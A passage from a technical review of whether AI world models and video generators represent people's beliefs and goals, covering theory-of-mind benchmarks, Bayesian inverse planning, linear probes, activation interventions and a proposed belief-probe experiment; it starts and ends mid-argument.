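But these rates can't describe the same set of videos as the table. Wan 2.6 got both prompts right in 51.1% of pairs, so it must have got at least 51.1% of the individual prompts right, but its accuracy in the table is 39.0%. Kling has the same problem (50.0% against 47.2%). LTX-2.3 got neither prompt right in 47.9% of pairs and one right in 43.8%, which implies an overall accuracy of about 30%, not 11.9%. Most of the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 48, so the pair results may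 come from a subset of about that size. In that case, the standard error for the leading models would be about 7 points, and their rates would still be well above 25%. But if Li and colleagues chose the subset because its videos showed clear actions, the rates would be too high for the full set. Their breakdown of actions and scenes doesn't match the table either, because Wan 2.2 got both the action and the state of the scene right in 34.8% of videos in the breakdown but got the action right in only 28.7% overall in the table.

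Li and colleagues use the term "Omniscient Bias" for one kind of failure, in which the model generates a person who acts on the facts in the image rather than on their beliefs. For example, a man goes straight to an object that he thinks is somewhere else. This error is expected from a model for which predicting that people act on the facts was right in 98 out of 100 clips.

It's not clear how common Omniscient Bias is. Veo scored 58.3% on prompts about beliefs, 58.6% on perception and 61.6% on desires. If Omniscient Bias caused most of its failures, Veo should have done much worse on beliefs than on desires, because what a person wants needn't conflict with the facts. A more direct measure would include only the videos in which the man goes to one of the two places. If he went to the object's real location in, say, 60% of the false-belief videos, but to the empty box in only 10% of the true-belief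 ones, the model's errors would be biased towards the facts. If the two rates were equal, the errors would show no such bias.

The main limit of the test is that the prompt states the belief, so the model has to turn the belief into an action but doesn't have to infer it from the scene. The wording could also help the model by accident, since mentioning a box makes the man more likely to open it. In a commercial system, a language model may rewrite the prompt before the video model receives it, so the language model may have chosen the action.

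Li and colleagues had little choice but to state the belief, because a single starting image can't show that someone moved a cup while the person was out of the room. To test whether a model infers beliefs, a researcher would have to give it two versions of earlier footage that differ only in whether the person sees the cup being moved.

### Inferring mental states from a scene

*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires models to infer mental states, because its prompts describe behavior and leave out what people think and want. In one prompt, a woman repeatedly fails to reach a pen under a table while a boy watches. A successful video shows the boy helping, so the model has to infer that she wants the pen and that he would notice.

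Peng and colleagues based the prompts on experiments in developmental and social psychology. Language models summarised each experiment, turned it into scenes that a short video could show, and removed words such as "realizes" and details that gave away the outcome. The language models didn't always remove enough. In the researchers' example of a corrected prompt, a woman notices that a man can't reach a book and walks towards the shelf, which leaves little for a video model to infer.

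The main test uses 135 prompts, nine for each of 15 experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers five yes-or-no questions about every video: whether the experiment's central event happens, the video matches the prompt, people behave in a socially coherent way, cues such as gaze are clear, and the picture is stable. The score is the percentage of "yes" answers, so a video in which the boy just stands there could still get several of them.

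The table groups the scores by type of task. The figures for each type are plain averages of its task scores, and the overall figures are those that Peng and colleagues report.

| Model | Goal-directed action | Joint attention | Coordination | Emotion and helping | Social norms | Helping based on what someone can see | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 77 | 77 | 86 | 85 | 74 | 84 | 80 |
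| Veo 3.1 | 74 | 78 | 75 | 78 | 68 | 53 | 72 |
| Hailuo 02 | 53 | 55 | 43 | 68 | 61 | 42 | 56 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 47 | 49 | 54 | 61 | 54 | 42 | 52 |
| Wan 2.2 | 50 | 48 | 56 | 57 | 36 | 33 | 48 |
| LongCat-Video | 29 | 44 | 46 | 47 | 25 | 40 | 39 |
| HunyuanVideo | 24 | 39 | 27 | 31 | 31 | 24 | 31 |
| LTX 1.0 | 24 | 27 | 29 | 29 | 31 | 18 | 28 |

Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 did well on most of these tasks, so the best models of 2025 could often generate a sensible response to what someone evidently wanted. The scores for single tasks are less reliable. Sora scored 38 out of 45 on helping based on what someone can see, and Veo scored 24, but those scores come from only nine prompts with five questions each.

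The automatic scores probably also overstate the social reasoning. Ten people rated 160 of the videos on the same five questions, and their ratings followed a pattern across models similar to Gemini's. But the people were stricter than Gemini about the central event and social coherence, and more lenient about the other three.

Peng and colleagues also varied how many cues, such as gaze, reaching and facial expression, each prompt contained. Kling's average fell from 58.0% with the most cues to 44.6% with the fewest, and Hailuo's fell from 62.6% to 49.8%. Sora's average rose from 73.8% to 79.4% as cues were removed, and Veo's rose from 66.6% to 75.8%. They conclude that the stronger models can infer intentions from less information. They also note that scoring could explain the rise, since a model can lose points for each extra cue it fails to show.

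The results don't extend to beliefs. Peng and colleagues started with 30 experiments and left half out of the main test, because current video models usually produce clips of only 5 to 10 seconds with one or two main actions. All five experiments they class as mental-state reasoning were in the half they left out. One was the Sally-Anne test, the standard test of false belief, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. Children of four or five typically understand that Sally will look in the basket. The main test also left out both levels of visual perspective taking.

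Peng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even the strongest models "fail systematically on belief-based inference". Their main results can't support this, because none of the 15 experiments depends on a false belief. A model that always showed Omniscient Bias could do well on nearly all of them. Between them, the two benchmarks test whether models can act on a false belief stated in the prompt and whether they can infer what people want from a scene. Neither set of main results shows whether a model can infer a false belief and act on it.

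### Working backwards from actions

If training on video isn't enough to make a model represent beliefs, engineers could design it to do so. The best-developed method is Bayesian inverse planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) traces it to work in the 2000s and 2010s by Verma and Rao, Baker and others, who treated understanding other people as a problem of probability.

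The method starts with a forward model, which gives the probability that a person with belief b and goal g takes action a. An observer sees the action and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

P(b, g | a) ∝ P(a | b, g) P(b) P(g).

(This version assumes that beliefs and goals are independent to begin with.)

Take the person who wants the cup. Before they move, the observer thinks it equally likely that they did or didn't see someone move it to the table. The observer also assumes that people go to the place where they think the cup is 90% of the time. The person then walks to the cupboard, its old place. The probability that they saw the move is now

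(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1.

The inference also depends on what the person wants. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they want a plate from the same cupboard, and that someone who wants a plate goes there 90% of the time, whatever they know about the cup. Walking to the cupboard is then weaker evidence of a false belief, and the probability that the person saw the cup move is about 27%. An observer who assumed the person wanted the cup would be too confident that the person had missed the move.

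The figure of 90% can itself come from a model of how people choose. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses

P(a | b, g) = exp(−βQ(b, a)) / Σ exp(−βQ(b, a′)),

where Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action, given what they believe, and the sum covers all the actions they could take. The constant β sets how reliably they choose the cheaper option. If walking to the wrong place costs an extra four metres, people choose correctly 90% of the time when β is about 0.55 per metre. If the cupboard and the table are so close together that the mistake costs only one metre, the same β gives 63%. Walking to the cupboard would then lower the probability that the person saw the move only to 0.37, because people are more careless when a mistake costs them little.

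For a longer sequence of actions, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps and updates the person's beliefs along the way. Once the person opens the cupboard and finds it empty, they no longer believe the cup is there. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) represents a person's belief as a probability for each place where each object could be. An observer can then run the forward model from these inferred beliefs to predict what the person will do next, which is the kind of prediction a world model needs.

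Inverse planning takes actions and places as inputs, so another system has to extract them from the video. LIRAS, the system in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), uses a vision-language model to identify the object in each cell of a grid and write it in a formal planning language. Inverse planning then gives a probability for each combination of beliefs and goals.

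Separate programs can also model physics and psychology. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) joins a program that simulates an agent's body to one that models its mind. In its example, taken from an experiment, an agent jumps a low wall but refuses a medium one to reach one target, and jumps a medium wall but refuses a high one to reach another. People who watch this expect the agent to choose the second target over the first, and the combined program predicts the same. It infers how much the agent values each target from how much effort the agent will make, which requires both programs because the physics program has no information about what the agent wants and the psychology program has none about walls.

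Other researchers have extended the approach to more complicated behavior. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) model the joint probability of a person's goals and the multi-step physical plans they could be following, and argue that robots interacting with people should use such models. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds relationships. When two people share several dishes, a standard model infers only that both wanted to try them all. The extended model can also infer how close they are, since friends and strangers share food differently.

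Inverse planning has the advantage of representing the belief explicitly, so a researcher can read it and change it. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind* cites the concern that deep learning systems may instead solve such tasks through shortcuts. But inverse planning is only as good as its forward model. If the cup had been in that cupboard for ten years, a person who saw it being moved might still walk there out of habit, and an observer who ignored habits would wrongly infer a false belief. The designer also has to list the possible goals and beliefs in advance, which is easy for a cup with two possible places but hard for an ordinary afternoon in a kitchen.

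### Writing down what each person knows

A language model can supply some of these possibilities, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, use one to record what everyone in a scene has seen, done and thought. They split prediction into two parts. For an agent i, the model first predicts what everyone else will do, and then what happens as a result:

p(A⁻ⁱₜ | Sₜ),

p(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, A⁻ⁱₜ, aⁱₜ).

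Here a is the action of agent i, A⁻ⁱ is the actions of all the others, and the state S includes people's mental states. The basic formula for a world model has no separate term for other agents' choices. These equations add one, but the model still has to predict its value. Zhou and colleagues prompt existing language models to make both predictions instead of training a new network.

Most of their experiments test only how well the state is represented. One language model reads a story and fills in a structured record of each time step, with the state of the surroundings and each person's observations, actions and thoughts. For the Sally-Anne story, it would record that Sally observed nothing when Anne moved the marble. A second model then receives the story and the record, and answers questions such as where Sally will look. The first model isn't given the questions.

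Zhou and colleagues compared this with giving the second model only the story. In both cases, the model reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows the average gain in percentage points from adding the record.

| Test | What the questions are about | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | Who knows what in a conversation that people join and leave | 11.1 | 7.4 to 14.8 |
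| ParaToMi | Where someone thinks an object is, in varied wording | 6.6 | 3.4 to 9.8 |
| ToMi | The same, in fixed wording | 5.2 | 1.3 to 9.1 |
| MMToM-QA | Beliefs and goals of someone looking for an object at home | 3.0 | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| HiToM | What one person thinks another person thinks | 2.2 | −0.8 to 5.4 |

The record helped in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. The paper's largest claim, a 51% improvement over OpenAI's o1 on FANToM, is a relative increase. The model's score rose from 41.5% to 62.3%, or 21 percentage points, on a sample of 64 conversations. A model gets credit for a FANToM conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly.

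The content of the record seems to matter more than its format. GPT-4o scored 85% on 100 ParaToMi stories without the record, 88% with it in a computer-readable format, and 89% with the same information as bullet points. However, for ToMi, the researchers instructed the model that writes the record to assume that people know where everything is when they enter a room. Unless the comparison model received the same instruction, part of the gain on ToMi could be due to that assumption.

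Keeping a record of who has seen what and reasoning from that record appear to be partly separate skills. OpenAI's o3-mini was worse than o1 at answering ParaToMi questions directly, but o1's score rose from 83.5% to 94.3% when it used o3-mini's records, a larger gain than it got from its own. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 of o1's wrong answers and traced 79.7% to mistakes in the record and only 7.8% to mistakes in reasoning from a correct one.

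They also tested whether predicting other people's reactions helps an agent to act. The agent proposes an action, and a language model predicts the next social state, including how the other person might interpret the action. The agent then revises its choice. This raised most agents' scores, by up to 18%, in 100 simulated conversations from SOTOPIA-hard, a set of situations in which two characters pursue private goals. Some combinations of models gained nothing or got worse. The gains were larger when the characters' goals conflicted than when the characters could cooperate.

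All of these tests use text. In a story, the sentence saying that Sally left the room already singles out the event that matters, whereas in a video her leaving is one movement among many. A video generator could still use a record like this if a separate language model wrote it. The language model would infer that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket and prompt the video model to show her looking there. Her behavior would then depend on her belief, although the video model might not represent that belief. Genie 4's design would suit this arrangement, since a Gemini model already steers its scenes. In a robot's planner, it could be slow if the language model had to predict people's reactions to hundreds of possible plans before each movement.

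### Building minds in or waiting for them to emerge

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, want to go further and predict the physical and social parts of a scene together. They divide the state of the world into the surroundings, each agent's body, each agent's beliefs and goals, and the relationship between every two agents. If p is the physical part and m the social part, they propose to learn

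T(p′, m′ | p, m)

in place of two separate functions, T(p′ | p) and T(m′ | m).

The cup example shows why the separate functions fail. Moving the cup changes the physical state. Whether the other person's belief changes depends on which way they were facing, which is also physical. Their belief then determines where they walk, which changes the physical state again. If T(m′ | m) received no physical input, seeing the cup move could never change anyone's beliefs.

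This is a good argument against disconnected models, but it doesn't require one undivided network. The separate programs for the agent's body and mind work because they exchange information, and Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest modular designs for future research. Their paper has no experiments. It also leaves open the hardest practical problem, which is where to get the training data, since cameras can record p but not m.

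In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review of more than 100 studies, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also argue for modeling minds explicitly. They point out that a physical world model predicts the effects of people's actions but doesn't describe how people's observations lead them to act. They therefore propose a state that includes what each agent has observed and remembers. They add that large language models on their own tend to match patterns and are unreliable at reasoning about what one person thinks another thinks.

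Yue and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that mental world models may emerge from physical ones. Their four generations of video-based world models add, in order, faithful depiction, interaction, planning and the ability to model rare events. Their suggestion is untested, but it is at least compatible with the information argument, since actions based on false beliefs are fairly rare, and a model that had already learned the common patterns would have more to gain from the remaining rare ones.

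Mathematically, a network that predicts T(p′ | p) from a long enough history could represent generated people's beliefs in its latent state without anyone having labelled them, much as the Othello model represented the state of the board. Liu and colleagues are right that a physical model's equations have no terms for beliefs, but this doesn't rule out a trained network representing them.

The benchmark results give the optimistic view some support. On MindWorldBench, Wan 2.6 scored 10 points higher than Wan 2.2 on intention accuracy, although its visual quality was slightly lower. Both have 14 billion parameters, so the gain didn't come from size. Size doesn't seem to help across developers, since the largest model with a published size (LTX-2.3, 22 billion parameters) scored 11.9% and the smallest (CogVideoX, 5 billion) scored 27.7%. But these scores measure how a model responds to a belief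 stated in text, so better handling of language could explain the improvement without any change in what the models infer from video.

Explicit modeling looks like the safer choice for systems that have to work soon, since the tests on text show that it can help and researchers can inspect the system's record of what each person knows. A training experiment could help show whether it will remain necessary. Researchers could train the same video model on several datasets that differ only in how often people act on false beliefs, say in 2% or 20% of clips. At 20%, a model could gain up to 0.72 bits per clip by tracking beliefs, about five times as much as at 2%. Researchers would then test each version on unfamiliar scenes, with tools in a workshop instead of cups in a kitchen, so that a rule about cupboards wouldn't be enough. If the version trained on more false beliefs did much better, the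 main obstacle would be the training data. If the people it generated still acted on the facts instead of their beliefs, the natural next step would be to add a separate record of what each person has seen.

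## How to look for agents inside a model

Tests on a model's output can mislead in both directions. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested multimodal language models, which take in video and text, on a set of short stories called GridToM. Each story has two characters in a grid of rooms, and something changes while the protagonist is inside one of them. The protagonist sees the change if the door is open and ends up with a false belief if it is closed. GPT-4o was right about the protagonist's belief in every closed-door story but in only 6.2% of the open-door ones. It almost always answered as though the protagonist had missed the change, so it would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of false beliefs.

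MindWorldBench concedes that a model may also make the opposite error, inferring the right intention but failing to render the action. Researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell these cases apart.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a world model keeps track of how far the person in the kitchen is from the fridge. The usual tool is a linear probe:

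1. Freeze the model, so that its weights stay the same throughout.
2. Run it on many clips. For each clip i, record the activations at one layer as a vector hᵢ, along with the true distance yᵢ.
3. Fit a linear regression on most of the clips. This means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖², where the last term penalises large weights and so reduces overfitting.
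4. Predict the distance ŷᵢ in clips from kitchens that played no part in step 3, and compute

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average distance. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always answering with the average. The score is negative if the probe does worse than that. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the person has seen the pan, the researcher fits a logistic regression instead and reports its accuracy.

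The held-out clips should come from scenes that are not in the training clips. Neighbouring frames of one recording are nearly identical, so a probe could score well by memorising them. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, most of the computation happened before the probe.

Controls help establish whether a probe's score is due to the model's training. One control shuffles the labels among the clips and fits the probe again. If the probe still scores well on held-out clips, the procedure is faulty. Another fits the probe to an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights, which shows how much of the score comes from the architecture alone. A third fits the probe directly to the pixels. If this probe scores as well as the one fitted to the trained model's activations, the information was already easy to read from the image, and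 the original score is no evidence that the model computed it.

### What probes find in world models

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used all three controls on two world models of Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the tokens of the next frame, while DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise. The table shows R² for Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Each model's score is from its best layer.

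| Probe fitted to | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Player's paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| IRIS or DIAMOND, shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |

The probe's near-perfect score for the controlled agent's paddle means very little because it does just as well on raw pixels. The ball's position, however, was much easier to read from the models than from raw pixels. A weighted sum of pixels could in principle give this position, but the ball covers so few pixels that the probe probably couldn't find the right weights from 10,000 frames. In IRIS, most of the improvement came from converting the frame into tokens (0.83), and the network that predicts the future added only 0.02.

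The untrained model is a weak control here. Random networks usually preserve much of the image, but this one scored about −1.2 even for the paddle. Perhaps its untrained tokeniser gave nearly every frame the same code, in which case no probe could have read anything from it.

The only variable in Zhang's study that concerns another agent is the height of the opponent's paddle in Pong. Zhang plots the probe's score for this variable but gives controls only for Breakout, which has no opponent. The opponent's paddle is as visible as the player's, so a probe could probably recover its height from the pixels alone. The paddle also tends to follow the ball, so a probe might estimate its height from the ball's position even if the model doesn't represent the opponent.

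*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) probed three latent models on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For positions, the probes' error was usually 0–7% of their error with shuffled labels. For velocities it was 3–22%, and it was consistently larger in models trained on images than in models given the true state. These tasks include no other agents, but the results suggest testing separately for an agent's position and velocity in tasks that do, because a person's velocity matters at least as much as their position to a robot that has to avoid them.

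A probe on the current state also doesn't test the model's predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by adding noise to the transitions of an exact simulator. Probes on the encoded states still scored a perfect 1, but the predictions got worse. They therefore compare the latent state that a model predicts H steps ahead with the one it computes from the real observation at that step. On this measure, two of the models (DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2) predicted poorly but still earned high rewards. For the pole on the cart, predictions from images went visibly wrong within 0.6 seconds. So to find out whether a model keeps track of someone behind a fridge door, a researcher should apply the probe to the predicted states too.

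### Information that a planner doesn't use

Even accurate information may have no effect on what a robot does. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of LeWM, a JEPA model that, like RoboJEPA, plans by minimising the distance ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² between the predicted final state and the goal state. The versions share an architecture and planner but differ in the extra tasks they learned during training. The table shows results for pushing a block into place. The last column is the rank correlation, across random plans, between the planner's distance and how close each plan actually came to the goal.

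| Version | State probe (R²) | Success (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM with no extra tasks | 0.90 | 49.3 | 0.28 |
| Also infers the action between two states | 0.89 | 64.0 | 0.42 |
| Four extra tasks | 0.89 | 71.3 | 0.41 |
| Infers the action between two states, and the next action towards the goal | 0.90 | 92.7 | 0.41 |

The probe scores are almost identical, but success varies by 43 percentage points. The rank correlation explains part of this, since the least successful version also ranked plans worst. It can't explain why the last version did so much better than the second, whose correlation was slightly higher. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck. The gap also depends on how long the models train. After ten passes through the data instead of one, the last version reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for plain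 LeWM.

A probe can recover information that barely affects the planner's choice. Suppose a latent state consists of two numbers: the cup's position in metres, and the person's position in metres multiplied by 0.01. A linear probe can recover the person's position exactly (R² = 1) by multiplying the second number by 100. Now suppose the planner minimises the squared distance between the final latent state and a goal state, in which the cup is on the shelf and the person hasn't moved. One plan leaves the cup 10 centimetres short and doesn't disturb the person, so the squared distance is 0.1² = 0.01. Another puts the cup in the right place but pushes the person half a metre aside, so the squared distance is (0.01 × 0.5)² = 0.000025. The planner chooses the second plan, although the latent state encodes the person's final position exactly.

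### Interventions, from Othello onwards

An intervention can show whether a model uses what a probe can read. The simplest kind adds a vector to the activations,

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction that the probe found and α sets the size of the change. The model then continues from h′. If v stands for the person's position, the person should appear somewhere else in the prediction, and the rest of the kitchen should stay the same.

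Much of this work began with Othello-GPT, a language model that learned Othello from lists of moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) labelled each disc as black or white and found that a nonlinear probe could read the board from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model stores whether each disc is "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, and that linear probes worked with these labels.

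A linear probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when m × t is +1. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from these two numbers, even though together they determine it.

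Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could also control the model's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. Othello is well suited to this because the rules determine which moves are legal after a disc changes from "yours" to "mine", so the researcher knows in advance what the model should predict. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board.

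This result is about agents only in a limited sense. The model represents the board relative to the player whose turn it is, so "mine" switches sides on every move and isn't a lasting representation of either player. Both players also see the whole board, so their beliefs about it never differ from the facts.

Interventions need controls as much as probes do. Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along the directions of its probes and measured how much the predictions changed. The correlation between the size of the shift and the size of the change was about 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle, which Zhang interprets as evidence that the model uses these directions. But a larger disturbance in almost any direction would change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way. (The OverSeer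 researchers' transfer of a figure between scenes was more specific in this respect, since anyone could see what had moved.)

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, ran a better-controlled intervention. They gave six language models long sequences of letters from random processes with hidden states. For each point in a sequence they computed the belief state, in the POMDP sense of the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. Linear probes recovered it with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the process and the model. They then replaced the current belief state b with a chosen one, b*, by computing

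h′ = h + E(b*) − E(b),

where E is a map from belief states to activations that they had fitted by regression. In the later layers, this moved the models' predictions for the next letter towards what b* implied. Inserting a random belief state instead did not move them towards that target. The effect therefore depended on the content of the change, as well as its size.

### Probes for beliefs and goals

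GridToM looked for beliefs about a story inside two open models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Li and colleagues gave each model a story and a statement about what someone believes. They trained a logistic probe on each attention head, one of the small parallel units that pass information between tokens. One label recorded whether the statement was correct from the protagonist's perspective, and the other whether it was correct from the perspective of an observer who sees everything. The two labels can differ in closed-door stories. Many heads from the middle layers onwards separated correct from incorrect statements, and in one of the best heads the four combinations of labels formed distinct clusters.

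The best heads' accuracy may be partly luck. LLaVA-Next-Video has about 1,000 heads, and the researchers held out 37 of the 148 stories to validate the probes. If each story counts once, the best of 1,000 probes guessing at random would get about 77% of those 37 right. But luck wouldn't explain why large numbers of heads are accurate, or why the early layers do so much worse than the later ones.

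A more serious problem is that the direction the probes find may stand for something like "this answer is right" rather than for what the protagonist thinks, because the labels record whether a statement is correct. Li and colleagues adapted their method from earlier work that steered language models towards truthful answers.

They also added the probe directions to the most accurate heads to see whether the models' answers improved. The best measure, as on MindWorldBench, is the share of pairs in which a model is right about both versions, here the open-door and the closed-door story. With video and text, LLaVA-Next-Video's share rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2-VL's share rose from 23.6% to 31.2%, but the 31.2% must be wrong or come from different stories. The steered model was right in 60.4% of open-door stories and 97.4% of closed-door ones, so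 it would have to be right about both versions in at least 57.8% of pairs.

The text also described the events, so the models may not have inferred much from the video. On video alone, none of the five multimodal models in the study got more than 7.2% of pairs right without steering.

The evidence on goals is stronger. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the next actions of agents that were visiting coloured locations in a certain order. The training data contained the agents' observations and actions but not their goals. In a grid world, a linear probe could still decode the location that an agent was heading for, with increasing confidence as the agent took more steps. This fits the estimate that goals are worth many more bits than false beliefs, because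 a route is hard to predict without information about its destination.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a small controller for each destination. Each controller uses a matrix U to change a layer's activations from e to e + Ue. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the network completed longer sequences of destinations, in orders it had not seen in training, with a high success rate. This worked best in the middle of the network, although the probe could read the destination up to the last layer. By the last layer, the network has probably already used the destination to choose an action, so changing the destination there is too late to change the action. A researcher who intervened only where the probe scored highest could easily, and wrongly, conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

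The controllers are weaker evidence than the probe. Each U was trained to produce the right behavior, so it may have added something new to the network instead of using the representation that the probe found. The probe decodes an agent's destination but not its beliefs, so its output would be the same for someone who knows where the cup is and someone who is wrong about it but happens to be walking the same way.

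### Whether competent agents must model other people

There is also a mathematical argument that looking inside may be unnecessary, because any sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model of its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe all of them. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent follows a fixed rule for choosing actions, and for any goal made up of at most n successive steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can query the agent can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

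√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot sometimes advances on a person, who steps aside with probability P. The researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left first and succeed if the person steps aside at most k times in the next 100 advances, or turn right first and succeed if the person steps aside more than k times. A competent robot chooses the option more likely to succeed. It turns right when k is small and left when k is large, and the value of k at which it switches, divided by 100, estimates P. Since the robot's choices reveal P, the robot must have learned it in some form.

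The theorem doesn't extend easily to what the person believes. If the state includes the person's beliefs, the robot can see them and has nothing to infer, because the theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state. The theorem also requires transitions to depend only on the state and the action. If the state leaves out the person's beliefs, this requirement fails, because people in the same state will behave differently depending on what they saw earlier.

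The state could also include visible history, such as whether the person was facing away when the robot moved the pan. The theorem would then imply that a competent robot has learned how people's behavior depends on that history, which is close to modeling beliefs. But the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, which is hard to satisfy when states include history, because a person who has watched the pan move can't go back to never having watched it. The robot would also have to be competent at goals that involve these situations many times.

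The error bound also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with a probability of 30% is at most 7 percentage points. For a probability of 2%, the share of people who acted on a false belief in the cup example, the bound is 2.1 points. An estimate of zero would be off by only 2 points, so a robot could meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned that people ever go to the wrong cupboard. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn some rare transitions. They add that they don't know what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables, and that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

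*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose at random. For random choices in a fully observed environment, the theorem requires δ to be below one half, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Partial observation is more realistic for a kitchen. But if all the goals concern things the robot can observe, two theories of what the person believes that predict the same observable behavior will lead to the same choices, so the robot's choices can't reveal which theory it uses. The theorem also concerns the agent's policy as a whole, so it doesn't show which activations to examine.

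### A belief probe for a video world model

The studies above probe world models for positions and language models for beliefs. The design proposed below would probe a video world model for a belief.

Each clip shows a kitchen with two closed cupboards, one on the left and one on the right. The robot takes a pan out of one, puts it in the other, and shuts both doors. The person knows where the pan was at the start, but turns away for three seconds, either just before the robot moves the pan or while it does so. Half of the people are holding eggs and want the pan, and the other half are holding a stack of plates and want the empty cupboard. Everyone then stands still for two seconds. The researcher records the model's activations during these two seconds, when the frames are identical whether or not the person saw the move. The model's memory has to reach back to the move, because otherwise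 the test will only show that the model no longer retains that information.

The label is the cupboard where the person last saw the pan, which the simulator can compute from their line of sight. The pan's final cupboard, whether the person saw the move, and what they want give eight combinations, which appear equally often. The table shows how often a probe would give the right label if it had learned to read something else.

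| What the probe reads | Saw the move, wants pan | Saw the move, has plates | Missed the move, wants pan | Missed the move, has plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's belief | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Where the pan is | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Where the pan was at the start | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Where the person will go | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Each of the three shortcuts is right half the time overall, no better than guessing. The people with plates are there to separate a belief from the action it leads to. Similarly, Balcells and colleagues checked that their probes found more than the probabilities of the next letter.

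The belief is also a product of two variables, like the colour of an Othello disc. Let p be +1 if the pan is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and let w be +1 if the person watched the move and −1 if they didn't. The person thinks the pan is on the left when p × w is +1. A linear probe can't compute this product from p and w, so it can succeed only if the network has already combined them. An untrained network might combine them by accident, so the most important control is a probe on an untrained network. The researcher should also fit one probe to shuffled labels and another to the pixels of the whole clip, including the part where the robot moves the pan.

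Sixty simulated kitchens, with 10 variations of each combination, would give 4,800 clips. The researcher fits the probes on 40 kitchens, chooses the best layer on another 10, and reports the accuracy on the last 10, so that the choice of layer doesn't inflate the result. An additional test set should use other ways of missing the move, such as leaving the room or standing behind a screen, because a probe that had learned only to detect turned backs would fail there. The researcher also needs some clips with real actors, because a model trained on real footage might not treat animated figures as people.

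For the intervention, let v be the average activation when the person thinks the pan is on the left minus the average when they think it is on the right, with every other factor balanced. The researcher adds v to the activations at several layers, or subtracts it, and generates 100 rollouts each way for each type of person. If the model uses the belief, adding v should send people who want the pan to the left more often, and people with plates to the right. The effect is

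I = ½ { [p₊(pan) − p₋(pan)] − [p₊(plates) − p₋(plates)] },

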